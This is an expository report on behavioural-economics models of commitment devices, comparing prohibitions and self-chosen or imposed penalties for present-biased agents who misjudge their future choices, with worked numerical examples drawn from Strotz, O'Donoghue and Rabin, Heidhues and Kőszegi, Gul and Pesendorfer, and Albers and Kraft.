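# Restricting Actions or Penalising Them: Commitment Devices for Agents That Misjudge Their Own Future Choices

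## What does it mean to misjudge your own future choices, and what can be done about it?

A commitment device is an arrangement someone makes in advance to make departing from a plan impossible or less attractive. For example, a writer might promise a friend a thousand dollars if a draft is late, or a drinker might keep no alcohol in the house. Such devices puzzle economists because an agent (whoever or whatever makes the choices) that always carried out its plans would gain nothing from them. But people plan one thing and later do another even when nothing unforeseen has happened, a pattern economists call dynamic inconsistency. Shefrin (2025) gives the example of people who put off until tomorrow what they could do today, then procrastinate again when tomorrow arrives.

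Many agents that give in to temptation don't expect to. Those that foresee their lapses can prepare for them, but the rest see no reason to. A commitment device can either remove the tempting action or penalise it, and the agent's beliefs about its own future behaviour affect both approaches.

The formal theory begins with *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956). Robert Strotz opened with the lines of the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He then proved that people who discount the future at anything other than a constant rate will revise their plans as the dates approach. Those who don't notice this about themselves become what Strotz called spendthrifts. Those who do notice can choose the best plan that they will actually follow, or they can precommit by restricting their future choices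 or penalising them ("either irrevocably or by contriving a penalty").

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) complained that economists had discussed inconsistency and precommitment without dealing directly with self-control. Thomas Schelling collected examples from ordinary life. Many of the examples listed in *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) come from his 1984 work, such as taking a fixed amount of cash to a party, buying junk food in small packets, or renting a motel room for the day to write in.

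### A model of present bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin, whose papers from 1999 onwards made people's beliefs about themselves central to the theory, illustrate the bias with an unpleasant job. They suggest that on 1 February, virtually everyone would rather do seven hours of it on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. But when 1 April comes, most people put the work off.

Ordinary impatience cannot account for this. The standard model multiplies well-being by the same factor δ for each period of delay. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) apply this model to someone who cares 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow. That person would give well-being a year from now a weight of 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, and so would care almost forty times more about now than about next year. Nobody does, so any noticeable impatience over a day must come from something special about the present.

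In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, captured this with a formula that Phelps and Pollak had used in 1968 to describe altruism between generations. Viewed from date t, total well-being is

U(t) = u(t) + β × [δ u(t+1) + δ² u(t+2) + δ³ u(t+3) + …]

where u is the well-being felt at each date. Laibson named the scheme quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The parameter β, a number between 0 and 1, measures present bias: it multiplies everything that comes later and leaves the present alone, so a lower β means a stronger bias. At β = 1 the bias disappears and the standard model returns. Since δ plays little part in what follows, it is simplest to set it to 1.

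In an invented example, an indulgence brings immediate pleasure worth 6 and later harm worth 10. Weighted equally, these add up to 6 − 10 = −4. Someone planning ahead with β = 0.5 halves both terms, because both are still in the future, and gets −2, so they resolve to abstain. When the moment arrives, only the harm is still in the future, so the value becomes 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 and they indulge. Economists refer to an earlier and a later "self", meaning the same person with different preferences at two dates.

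So far the example contains a bias but no misjudgement. Strotz distinguished people who foresee the reversal from people who do not, but he analysed only the first group. According to O'Donoghue and Rabin, George Akerlof was the first to study the second group seriously, in 1991. O'Donoghue and Rabin formalised the intermediate case in *Choice and Procrastination* (2000, published in 2001) by adding a second parameter, β̂ ("beta-hat"), which is the value of β that the agent believes its future selves will have. A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β and predicts itself correctly. A naive agent has β̂ = 1 and expects to want later exactly what it wants now. A partially naive agent has a β̂ between β and 1, so it foresees a problem but underestimates it.

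In the example, the agent expects its later self to value indulging at 6 − 10β̂. That figure turns negative once β̂ exceeds 0.6.

| Agent (true β = 0.5) | β̂ | Expected value of indulging to the later self | Prediction | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 0.5 | +1 | indulge | indulge |
| Partially naive, slightly | 0.55 | +0.5 | indulge | indulge |
| Partially naive, more so | 0.8 | −2 | resist | indulge |
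| Naive | 1 | −4 | resist | indulge |

An agent with β̂ above 0.6 therefore expects to resist and sees no need for a device. The agent at 0.55 knows that it will give in and misjudges only how strong the temptation will be. This error starts to matter when the agent has to set the size of a penalty.

Although all four agents in the table behave alike, mistaken beliefs can themselves do a great deal of harm when an agent can put something off. Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, considers a task that lowers utility by 1 on completion and raises it by 5 one period later, for an agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. Doing it at once is worth −1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 1. Doing it one period later is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × (−1 + 0.8 × 5) = 1.2, and doing it two periods later is worth 0.96, so the agent would like to wait exactly one period. If its β̂ exceeds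 5/8, it is sure that it will act next time, so it waits. Next time it reasons in the same way, and it never does the task. A sophisticated agent knows that tomorrow's self will also want to wait, so it cannot rely on acting tomorrow and does not delay for ever. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that for any β̂ above β, however small the gap, there is some set of tasks on which the agent procrastinates indefinitely.

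Asheim prefers a different account of partial naivete, in which the agent assigns some probability to its present preferences persisting into the next period. That agent allows for the possibility that it will fail, whereas an agent with too high a β̂ is certain of what it will do and is then surprised. The β̂ account is more direct for studying misjudgement. Bryan and colleagues, who compare it with a close relative of Asheim's, find it easier to call a broken contract a mistake when the agent was sure of keeping it.

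### Restriction and penalty on one scale

A restriction removes an action from those the agent can take. A restriction imposed by an outsider is usually called a ban or prohibition. A penalty leaves the action available but reduces the agent's payoff from taking it.

With a restriction in force, the agent in the example ends at 0 instead of −4. A penalty of size p, felt at the moment of indulging, lowers the value of indulging to the later self from 1 to 1 − p. If the agent keeps to its plan when indifferent, any p of at least 1 is a sufficient penalty, meaning one large enough to change what the agent does. The agent then resists, never incurs the penalty, and also ends at 0. With a penalty of 0.5, indulging is still worth +0.5 to the later self, so the agent indulges and ends at −4.5, which is worse than with no device.

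How large a penalty must be depends on when it hurts. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that present bias applies to well-being rather than payments, and that paying money today usually means consuming less later. The later self therefore multiplies such a fine by β, as it does the other later harms. Its sum becomes 1 − 0.5p, and the smallest sufficient penalty doubles to 2.

Despite their different names, the two tools lie on one scale. Bryan and colleagues define a commitment device as an arrangement that makes certain choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive", and they place devices on a spectrum. At the soft end are arrangements with only a psychological cost, such as a savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". At the hard end the cost is so high that the choice is gone for practical purposes. (They exclude arrangements meant to influence other people, and also ordinary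 advance purchases such as concert tickets, unless the buyer's aim is to hold to a plan.)

A restriction that the agent can evade works like a penalty equal to the effort of evading it. Suppose the agent locks the tempting thing away, but breaking the lock takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.4. The later self would gain 1 from giving in, so it breaks the lock. If breaking the lock took effort equivalent to a loss of 3, the later self would leave it alone, just as it would if there were no lock but a penalty of 3. For any real prohibition, then, it matters how much effort evasion takes and whether that outweighs the temptation in the moment.

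Laibson's model of saving contains the same equivalence. His consumers can hold an asset that they are free to sell, but the money arrives one period after they start the sale. This delay is enough to restrain them because it takes away the advantage of the present. If the agent in the running example had to order its indulgence one period ahead, pleasure and harm would both lie in the future. The order would be worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, so the agent would not place it. Laibson notes that instant access at a sufficiently high transaction cost could replace the delay. Retirement schemes take both forms. Many pensions effectively bar access before retirement, while some American retirement accounts allow early withdrawal for a penalty.

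The equivalence between restrictions and penalties has limits. A saver who wants to be punished for failing to save may not find anyone able to do it. Laibson explains that American courts enforce contractual damages that reflect a real loss but generally refuse to enforce sums meant only to deter, and the outside party loses nothing when the saver defaults. Under a rival theory of temptation, the two tools differ even when both succeed. In the β model, an option that the agent does not take does not harm it. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed instead that a tempting option can hurt merely by being on the menu, because resisting it takes effort. In Bryan and colleagues' illustration, a diner who orders fish may still be worse off for having seen the steak. If this theory is right, a restriction spares the agent an effort that a penalty might not, unless the penalty is heavy enough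 to remove the temptation too.

### Better off by whose standard?

Calling 0 an improvement on −4 takes the planner's side, since the tempted self values indulging at +1. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend this choice. They judge an outcome by long-run utility, which uses the preferences the agent holds before temptation arrives and amounts to setting β = 1. In the rest of this report, "long-run welfare" means this measure.

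Using the earlier self's preferences to judge later choices needs a justification. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who control an estate in turn, each favouring himself, and he doubted that respecting "the consumer's" wishes had any meaning when there were so many consumers. Asheim develops this objection by considering two defences of long-run utility. The first treats β below 1 as a fault for the analyst to correct, which is paternalistic. The second treats long-run utility as the view of the self at the very start, before any choice arises, which makes that self a dictator over all the later ones.

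A defender can reply that the later self's pleasure still enters the sum at its full value of 6, and only the extra weight drops out. The defender can add that only the planner has no immediate payoff at stake, because β multiplies both sides of a choice between two future dates and cancels. Strotz had doubts but reached a similar practical conclusion. He would trust people to divide their resources among future dates as well as any state could, provided that none of those dates was close, and he suggested a gap of a couple of years.

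Long-run utility is also easier to defend as a standard because the main alternative, the Pareto criterion, often leads to the same conclusion. Under that criterion, one course of action beats another only if the agent prefers it from every point in time. This gives no ranking for a single temptation, because the planner and the tempted self disagree. If the temptation returns every day, today's self gains 1 by indulging but counts each future indulgence as 0.5 × (−4) = −2. Every self except the last, who has no later temptations to consider, would therefore rather that all the selves from that day on resisted than that all of them gave in. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the two criteria often agree in this way. They conjecture that economists will come to regard long-run utility as the best single standard, but grant that the field has not agreed on one.

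The Pareto criterion can fail to rule out absurd choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine one task that costs nothing and yields 1 in every later period, and another that costs a trillion and yields 1.01. The criterion does not count doing the second task as inefficient, because later selves, who don't bear the cost, prefer the extra 0.01. This happens even if the agent has no present bias.

Asheim revises the criterion because, he argues, it compares selves with different histories, one who has paid and one who has not. In his version, one strategy beats another if the agent values what will actually follow from it at least as highly at every possible decision point, and more highly at some point. The results do not always match long-run utility. For the task described above, long-run utility favours acting at once with certainty, but Asheim calculates that an agent that cannot commit, and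 acts with the same probability in each period, would at every point prefer that probability to be about 0.72.

The two standards nearly agree about devices, however. If Asheim's agent can commit today, free of charge, to doing the task next period, then always committing beats every other strategy that treats each period alike. The agent will regret the commitment when the moment comes, but this regret doesn't count under Asheim's criterion because the selves up to the point of commitment all agreed. The running example works the same way. Adopting a restriction is better by the planner's own preferences, and at the later point where no restriction exists, both strategies lead to the same act, so adopting it wins. Asheim's criterion doesn't rank resisting against indulging for an agent without a device, but it does favour the device, which is the more useful result for comparing restrictions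 with penalties.

A harder objection is that a person may know less when she makes a commitment than when she later wants to break it. Bryan and colleagues describe a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract before a ten-mile training session agreeing to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. She may know better during the run how much it hurts, and may have signed the contract relying on a faded memory of the pain. If so, her change of mind is a correction, and the contract forces her into a mistake. Long-run utility does not settle which estimate of the harm is right, because it only specifies which weights to use. The 6 and the 10 in this report's recurring example are correct by construction, but in other cases someone has to have measured the values.

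### Three questions that need separate answers

Arguments about restrictions and penalties often mix up three questions. One is which tool works if someone sets it correctly. In the example, a restriction that holds and a penalty of 1 work equally well, since both move the agent from −4 to 0. This comparison doesn't depend on β̂, because only the true β determines what the later self does.

The agent's choice of tool depends on β̂, and it may choose neither. An agent with β̂ = 0.8 expects to resist unaided, so it sees either kind of device as a nuisance. As Laibson (2018) puts it in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, "Naïve agents prefer freedom". Even an agent that fully understands its own bias can turn down a device. *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) models a one-hour chore with a cost that varies from day to day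 around $20 and a loss of $5 for each day of delay. With β = 0.7 and a standard deviation of $11.55 in the cost, a fully sophisticated agent refuses a free binding deadline because it values the freedom to pick a day when the cost is low. A partially naive agent would commit in fewer cases, and an agent with β̂ = 1 would never commit. These results are calculated from assumed values, but they give reason not to treat a refusal as proof that the device would not help.

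A choice that looks like commitment does not prove foresight either. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of people who keep buying small packets of snacks at a higher price. These people may be guarding against their own appetite, or they may equally be making the same wrong prediction every week that they will not want much.

The remaining question is which tool an outsider should impose. An outsider can impose a device even on a naive agent, because the device does not depend on the agent's forecast being right. Laibson observes that teachers ban laptops and set early deadlines, though students mostly do not ask for these rules and schools mostly do not advertise them. But the outsider takes over two tasks from the agent. The outsider must estimate the pleasure, the harm and the true β, and must decide to apply the long-run standard to someone who may not accept it at the moment of choice.

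## Why do self-chosen penalties fail agents who only half foresee temptation?

Some people who are neither fully naive nor fully sophisticated know they have a problem but take steps that don't solve it. For example, some drug users limit their own access to a drug and later go out of their way to get round the limit. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009) modelled this middle group in *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*. They grant that uncertainty about the future might explain some of these failures, but they attribute them to people's mistaken forecasts of their own preferences. In their model, an agent that sets its own penalty can end up worse off than if it had set none, and a more accurate forecast can increase the loss.

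### A penalty sized for the wrong temptation

The model has two periods. In period 0 the agent plans, and in period 1 it either consumes a harmful product or abstains. The period-0 self wants to abstain, but the period-1 self wants to consume. In period 0 the agent can set a penalty k that it will incur at the moment it consumes. Setting the penalty has a price p(k), which is zero when k is zero and rises at an increasing rate as k grows. The agent pays this price in period 1 whether or not it consumes. Both selves give k and p(k) full weight.

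Heidhues and Kőszegi illustrate this with a gambler who asks casinos to put her on their exclusion lists. Here k is the cost of travelling to the nearest casino that will still admit her, and p(k) is the cost of getting onto the lists of every closer casino.

The smallest cost that stops the later self is

k* = u(1, β) − u(0, β)

where u(1, β) is the value the later self places on consuming and u(0, β) the value it places on abstaining. In the running example (pleasure 6, later harm 10, true β = 0.5) these values are 6 − 10β and 0, so k* is 1. But the planner works with β̂, because that is what it believes β to be. It therefore sets k at 6 − 10β̂, or at zero if that figure is negative. A smaller penalty would, by its own forecast, hurt without changing anything, and a larger one would cost more to arrange and achieve no more.

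Suppose devices are almost free, so that p(k) is too small to affect the totals but still makes the agent choose the smallest penalty it thinks sufficient. An agent with β̂ = 0.55 chooses a penalty of 0.5, which is half of what it needs, so it indulges and ends with a total of −4.5.

| β̂ (true β = 0.5) | Penalty chosen | Later self | Long-run welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | indulges | −4 |
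| 0.8 | 0 | indulges | −4 |
| 0.58 | 0.2 | indulges | −4.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | indulges | −4.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.9 | indulges | −4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | resists | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | resists | 0 |

A ban that held would bring every agent in the table to 0.

As β̂ falls from 1, welfare stays at −4 until β̂ reaches 0.6. Welfare then falls towards −5 as β̂ approaches the true value of 0.5, and jumps to 0 at exactly 0.5. All agents with β̂ above 0.5 behave the same way, so the decline comes entirely from heavier penalties that fail to deter. Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that educating consumers about their taste for immediate gratification can make them worse off. In the example, a lesson that moved an agent's β̂ from 0.8 to 0.51, much closer to the truth, would lower its welfare by 0.9.

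Overestimating the bias does less damage than underestimating it. The agent chooses a larger penalty than it needs, resists temptation, and never incurs the penalty, so it loses only the extra price. If the price is p(k) = 0.2k², a sophisticated agent pays 0.2 for a penalty of 1, and an agent with β̂ = 0.3 pays 1.8 for a penalty of 3. Only extreme pessimism undoes the benefit. At β̂ = 0.1 the agent thinks it needs a penalty of 5, which would cost 5 to arrange and save it only 4, so it buys nothing and ends at −4.

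The shortfall grows if the penalty is a fine that hurts later. The smallest sufficient fine is then 2. An agent with β̂ = 0.55 sets the fine at 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, and ends at −4.91. With β̂ = 0.51, the fine is about 1.76 and the agent ends at −5.76. Both agents overestimate their resolve and how much the fine will hurt.

Any agent with β̂ below 0.6 knows that it needs help, and a complete ban would protect it even if its forecast is inexact. But the agent expects the small penalty to work too, so it chooses the penalty if the ban costs even slightly more to arrange.

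People can also often evade the restrictions they impose on themselves easily, so these restrictions act as penalties of uncertain size. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe someone who buys too small a packet of crisps for a football match, then drives to the supermarket at half-time for more. She still gains the weight, and she misses the start of the second half. Drug users who take a medicine that makes the drug unpleasant run a similar risk, because if the dose is too weak to stop them, they suffer the unpleasantness as well as the harm of the drug. The same may happen with savings plans. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports that 55 per cent of clients in a field experiment defaulted on plans whose penalties they had set themselves, possibly because those penalties were too low.

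### When a near miss is good enough

The steep loss for agents with almost perfect self-knowledge depends on their being able to fine-tune the penalty. If penalties come only in whole units, an agent with β̂ = 0.55 that wants a penalty of 0.5 has to take 1, which is enough. Finer steps protect fewer agents. With steps of 0.4, the agent with β̂ = 0.51 rounds 0.9 up to 1.2 and resists, but the agent with β̂ = 0.55 rounds 0.5 up to 0.8 and ends at −4.8. Rounding up most reliably helps agents that are already close to the truth, who are harmed most in the original model.

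Partial foresight also does less harm when the agent can choose how much to consume. Suppose consuming an amount x gives an immediate pleasure of 6x − x²/2 and a later harm of 10x, and the penalty is k per unit. With no penalty, the later self chooses x = 1 and long-run welfare is −4.5. An agent with β̂ = 0.55 again sets k at 0.5, expecting to consume nothing, but actually consumes 0.5, and welfare rises to about −2.4. With β̂ = 0.51, the agent sets a penalty of 0.9, which cuts consumption to 0.1 and raises welfare to about −0.5. In this example, even the weak penalty improves welfare, and better self-knowledge improves it further. Heidhues and Kőszegi don't claim that this always happens, because even when consumption is continuous, an agent whose penalty is still too weak can lose by becoming more pessimistic.

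An agent can also avoid this failure if it is unsure about its future tastes. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, use probability to model partial naivety, as Asheim does. Their agent knows exactly what its tastes might change into but is unsure whether they will change, whereas an agent that is certain of β̂ = 0.55 is wrong about the size of the change.

This difference reverses the effect of better self-knowledge. If the price is still 0.2k², an agent that puts probability q on its true bias of 0.5 and the rest on having no bias considers only two options, no penalty and a penalty of 1. Anything in between would fail if the agent were biased. The penalty's price is 0.2, and the expected loss without it is 4q. The agent therefore buys the penalty once q exceeds 0.05, and it works. Below that point the agent buys nothing and ends at −4, so learning more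 about itself never hurts it. In Eliaz and Spiegler's setting, a profit-seeking firm supplies the commitment, but they too find that more naive agents never do better, judged by their preferences at the time of signing.

Heidhues and Kőszegi extend the idea to an agent that gives some probability, q, to its true bias and the rest to a milder one. Suppose the milder value of β is 0.55 and the agent chooses between a penalty of 0.5, priced at 0.05, and a penalty of 1, priced at 0.2. The weaker penalty saves 0.15 but leads to a loss of 4.5 if the true bias applies, so the agent prefers the stronger one whenever q is above one in thirty. An agent that gives its true bias a 5 per cent chance therefore resists and ends at −0.2. An agent that is certain of 0.55 indulges and ends at −4.55, although the two agents' average forecasts of β differ by only 0.0025.

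A q of 2 per cent is too low for the agent to choose the stronger penalty when the milder value is 0.55, so the old pattern partly returns. If the milder value falls to 0.53, the agent raises its futile penalty from 0.5 to 0.7 and does worse. At 0.52, the stronger penalty has so little extra downside that the agent switches to it and resists temptation, so its welfare jumps before its beliefs are fully accurate.

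Uncertainty about future temptation protects the agent only if its beliefs include its actual level of temptation. Suppose the agent spreads its beliefs evenly between 0.52 and 0.56. It sets a penalty of 0.8, which would stop the most tempted self it considers possible, but its actual self indulges anyway. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that agents with densely packed beliefs behave this way, so their welfare falls as the worst case they consider approaches the truth without reaching it. When beliefs are spread more widely, greater pessimism can instead raise welfare. The agent already accepts some chance that it will indulge and pay the penalty, and as that chance grows it prefers a smaller penalty, which reduces the loss.

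Moving probability onto the true β never lowers welfare, however the agent's optimistic beliefs are distributed. The sharp drop in welfare just short of perfect self-knowledge therefore depends a good deal on the assumption that the agent is certain of its beliefs. The more lasting danger seems to be that the worst case the agent considers is too mild, which can happen even when it is quite uncertain about itself.

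### When the option hurts even if the agent resists

In the cases so far, removing an action has helped only agents that would otherwise have taken it. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) starts with someone who wants in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger at noon. In the morning, she ranks a menu with only the vegetarian dish highest and a menu with only the hamburger lowest. If she ranks a menu with both strictly between them, she expects to order the vegetarian dish but to find it unpleasant to resist the hamburger.

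Gul and Pesendorfer show that a few conditions on such rankings lead to a formula for the value of a menu A:

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maxima run over the options on the menu. The function u gives the value of an option when the agent has committed to it and nothing else is on offer, and v measures how tempting it is. The agent chooses the option with the highest u + v. Self-control lowers the agent's utility by the gap between v for the most tempting option and v for the chosen one, so only the strongest temptation on the menu matters. In this theory the morning self and the noon self don't disagree, so removing an unwanted temptation is a clear gain, and nobody has to decide which self's wishes should count.

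In the running example, abstaining has a u of 0 and indulging has a u of −4. Call the strength of the urge to indulge T, and assume there is no urge to abstain. Resisting then gives the agent a payoff of −T because of the discomfort, and giving in gives it −4. An agent with T = 3 resists and gets −3. Removing the option to indulge raises its payoff to 0, even though it abstains either way.

Penalties have to be larger here to match the restriction. Suppose a penalty of k makes indulging worse by k and also reduces the urge by k. With k = 1, the agent still resists and its discomfort drops to 2. The discomfort disappears, as it does under the restriction, only at k = 3. This agent already resists without a penalty, so the smallest penalty that changes behaviour is the wrong thing to look for.

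In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) tested in a laboratory whether anyone has such preferences. Her subjects did a tedious attention task for money, and the temptation was to give up some earnings to read a sensational personal story written by someone in the room. Before the task they ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, a free choice, and the story for certain. Between 23 and 36 per cent, depending on how strictly she classified them, ranked no access first, a free choice second and the story for certain last. Only 2.5 per cent gave the ranking that standard present bias implies, in which a free choice is no better than giving in for certain.

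People who expect to give in some of the time would also rank the free choice in the middle. Toussaert therefore asked for predictions, and almost everyone in the group said they would resist. She then assigned the arrangements partly at random, so that some people who wanted the restriction had to do without it. Only one member of the group read the story, compared with more than 20 per cent of the other subjects. Subjects across the whole sample did worse at the task when the story was available, which suggests that resisting took effort. The experiment supports the idea that an option can hurt people who don't take it. It offers less guidance about people who misjudge their temptations, because the story was a mild temptation and this group predicted its own behaviour well.

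If the effect extends to stronger temptations, counting how many people give in will understate the value of removing those temptations. Toussaert gives the example of a smoking ban, which may help current smokers quit and also spare former smokers the strain of staying off cigarettes.

Heidhues and Kőszegi extend this theory by letting the agent underestimate the urge. A simplified version of their extension, with almost free penalties, uses the numbers above. Suppose the true urge is 6. Without a device, the agent gives in and ends at −4. It chooses a penalty, k, equal to the urge it expects, because that would remove all the discomfort it foresees. The later self resists if the remaining urge, 6 − k, is no greater than the loss from giving in, 4 + k, which is true for any penalty of 1 or more.

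An agent that expects an urge of 0.5 sets a penalty of 0.5, gives in and ends at −4.5. One that expects an urge of 1 just manages to resist, but its remaining discomfort of 5 leaves it at −5. Welfare then rises steadily as the forecast becomes more accurate. An agent that expects 3, half the true figure, ends at −3, which is better than having no device, and one with an accurate forecast ends at 0. A little self-knowledge still makes the agent worse off, as before, but it no longer needs a perfect forecast to gain.

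The curve is gentler in this theory for two reasons. First, the agent chooses a larger penalty than it needs to secure good behaviour, because the extra penalty further reduces its discomfort. Second, the later self switches from giving in to resisting when the two are equally good, so welfare doesn't jump. In the β model, by contrast, the planner and the later self disagree, so a switch that leaves the later self indifferent can greatly benefit the planner. A restriction still does better than the penalty for every agent that underestimates its urge, because it leaves no discomfort, regardless of what the agent expected.

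The extension assumes that the agent knows what will tempt it and misjudges only how strongly. *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control* (Ahn, Iijima and Sarver, 2020) sets out the formal conditions for this case and contrasts it with a consumer who expects sweets to tempt her but then gives in to salty snacks. Neither a heavy penalty on sweets nor a ban on having them in the house would help her.

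Wanting a commitment device is also a poor sign of self-knowledge. Ahn and colleagues construct two people who make identical choices when tempted. The first predicts those choices correctly, while the second is too optimistic about them yet has the greater desire for commitment. The optimist expects to feel tempted more often than the first person expects to, and wrongly believes that she will resist.

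## Can a penalty achieve more than a prohibition?

In the β model, an outsider who knows an agent's true β can stop it from giving in to a single temptation equally well with a ban or a large enough penalty. This no longer holds for projects with many steps. A naive agent decides at each step whether to carry on, based on a forecast of its later steps that is often wrong. Bans and penalties change this forecast in different ways. Computer scientists have proved that penalties can get a naive agent to finish some projects for a smaller reward than any ban can, but this does not necessarily make the agent better off.

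### Projects drawn as networks

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, represent a project as a network that they call a task graph. Each point is a state of progress, and each arrow is a task that leads from one state to another and takes a certain amount of effort. The agent begins at a start point and collects a reward r if it reaches the goal.

At each state, the agent compares all the routes to the goal. It counts the next task at its full cost, multiplies the cost of every later task by β, and picks the route with the lowest total. If this perceived cost is no more than βr, the agent does the first task on the route. Otherwise it gives up. At the next state it compares the routes again and may change its mind. Kleinberg and Oren's agent is naive, so it doesn't foresee these changes when it plans.

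In one example, a student on a three-week course has to complete two projects. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one takes 4, and a week with both takes 9. Passing is worth 16, but with β = 0.5 it feels like 8. She does nothing in the first week, planning to do one project in each of the other two. In the second week, doing one project now and one later feels like 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, while leaving both to the end feels like 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so she waits again. In the last week, doing both projects would take 9 units of effort, which is more than 8, so she drops out.

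Her instructor can prevent this by requiring the first project by the end of week two. She then passes with a total effort of 9, and her long-run welfare is 16 − 9 = 7 instead of −2. A fee of just over 0.5 for ending week two without a project would work just as well, and she would never pay it.

The two tools work equally well in this example, but they differ when an option that the agent never uses keeps it working. Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, describe a student, Alice, who can pass a course either by doing homework every week, which takes 1 unit of effort each time, or by giving a single presentation, which takes 3. She can switch to the presentation in any week if she has done all the homework so far. Her β is 1/3, so passing, which is worth 6, feels worth 2 to her.

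Presenting now feels like 3, which is too much. Doing this week's homework and presenting next week feels like 1 + 3/3 = 2, which is just acceptable, so Alice does the homework. She reasons the same way each week, so she does all the homework and never presents. If the course lasts ten weeks, she puts in 10 to gain 6. If the teacher had abolished the presentation, she would have faced ten weeks of homework, which feels like 1 + 9/3 = 4, and she would have dropped the course on the first day.

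### Why penalties can work for a smaller reward

Albers and Kraft compare two powers that a designer (whoever sets the rules of the project) might have: prohibiting tasks, which deletes them from the network, and penalising tasks, which adds a fee that the agent pays when it does them. The designer can penalise any task but doesn't benefit from the fees, which could go to charity, for example. For each power, they ask how small a reward can still get a naive agent to the goal.

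Penalties never do worse than prohibitions by this measure, because a fee of r + 1 stops the agent from choosing a task even when the agent discounts the fee. Albers and Kraft prove that the reward needed under the best prohibition is at most 1/β times the reward needed under the best penalties, and that some projects come arbitrarily close to this limit.

Let D be the total effort of the cheapest route. The ratio can't exceed 1/β, because the best prohibition needs a reward of at most D/β and the best penalties need at least D. For the prohibition, the designer can delete everything except the cheapest route. The agent then never perceives more than D ahead of it, because discounting only makes costs look smaller. A reward of D/β feels like D, so it is always enough. With penalties, fees only add to costs, so every route feels like at least βD at the start. The agent won't begin unless the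 reward feels at least that large, which requires a reward of at least D.

The other half of the proof requires a project on which prohibitions do almost this badly. Albers and Kraft build one by altering Alice's course, using a small number ε that the designer can choose. With β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the course has 1,600 exercises that cost 0.005 each. Before each exercise, Alice can sign up for a presentation instead. Signing up costs nothing, but the presentation follows one step later, costs 2, and is then her only way to pass.

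Prohibitions alone cannot get Alice to pass if the reward is below 4, because it then feels like less than 2. If she signs up, she will refuse to present when the time comes, so she can pass only by doing all the exercises. From any point in the first half of the course, finishing them feels like at least 800 × 0.0025 = 2. Signing up now feels like 0.5 × 2 = 1, while doing another exercise and signing up later feels like at least 1.005. Alice will therefore use any sign-up that the designer leaves open in the first half. If the designer closes all of them, she must do at least 800 exercises before she can sign up. That again feels like 2 or more, which exceeds the reward, so she doesn't start.

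If the designer leaves every sign-up open but charges a fee of 0.1 for each, signing up now feels like 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Doing one exercise and signing up at the next step feels like 0.005 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 2) = 1.055, so Alice does the exercise. The numbers are the same at the next step, so she does another. A reward of 2.2 feels like 1.1, enough to keep her going through all 1,600 exercises. The ratio of the two rewards is 4/2.2, or about 1.8, and it approaches 1/β = 2 as ε shrinks.

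The fee works because Alice misjudges her own future choices. She feels a fee in full if it is due now but halves it if it is due later, so signing up at the next step always looks slightly better than signing up now. For roughly the first 1,180 exercises, she believes she is about to sign up. After that, she is close enough to the end to plan on finishing the exercises.

A ban cannot produce this effect. Alice keeps working only if signing up looks unattractive now but attractive at the next step. Each later sign-up eventually becomes the current one, so if the designer removes it to eliminate the temptation, it also disappears from Alice's earlier plans, along with the false hope that kept her working.

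### Efficient for whom?

Albers and Kraft describe penalties as up to 1/β times more efficient than prohibition. They measure efficiency by the size of the reward, which the designer pays, and don't count Alice's effort. The table adds her effort and her long-run welfare, which are calculated from their construction but do not appear in their paper.

| Device | Reward on offer | What Alice does | Effort | Long-run welfare |
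|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | signs up, then refuses to present | 0 | 0 |
| Sign-up fee of 0.1 | 2.2 | completes 1,600 exercises | 8 | −5.8 |
| Best prohibition | 4 | signs up and presents | 2 | +2 |

Compared with the best prohibition, the fee saves the designer 1.8 but leaves Alice 7.8 worse off. Without any device, she would have stopped at no cost. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, penalties hurt the agent when they fail to deter it. Here, Alice is worse off even though the penalty works as the designer intended and she never pays it.

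The prohibition in the last row has no effect. At a reward of 4, Alice signs up and presents even if the designer deletes nothing, and no deletion would make a smaller reward sufficient. So in this example, the theorem effectively compares charging a fee with paying the agent more.

Alice's loss also has no upper limit. If the course had 3,200 exercises, she would make the same comparison at the start and at almost every later step, and she would spend 16 to collect the same 2.2.

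A prohibition that leaves only one route can't cause this kind of loss. The agent begins only if the reward feels at least as large as the perceived effort of that route, which is never less than β times its total effort. The reward must therefore be at least as large as the total effort, so an agent that finishes ends at 0 or better. It can still lose by giving up halfway if the reward is too small for a later task. A prohibition that leaves several routes open doesn't prevent this kind of loss, because false hope can still mislead the agent.

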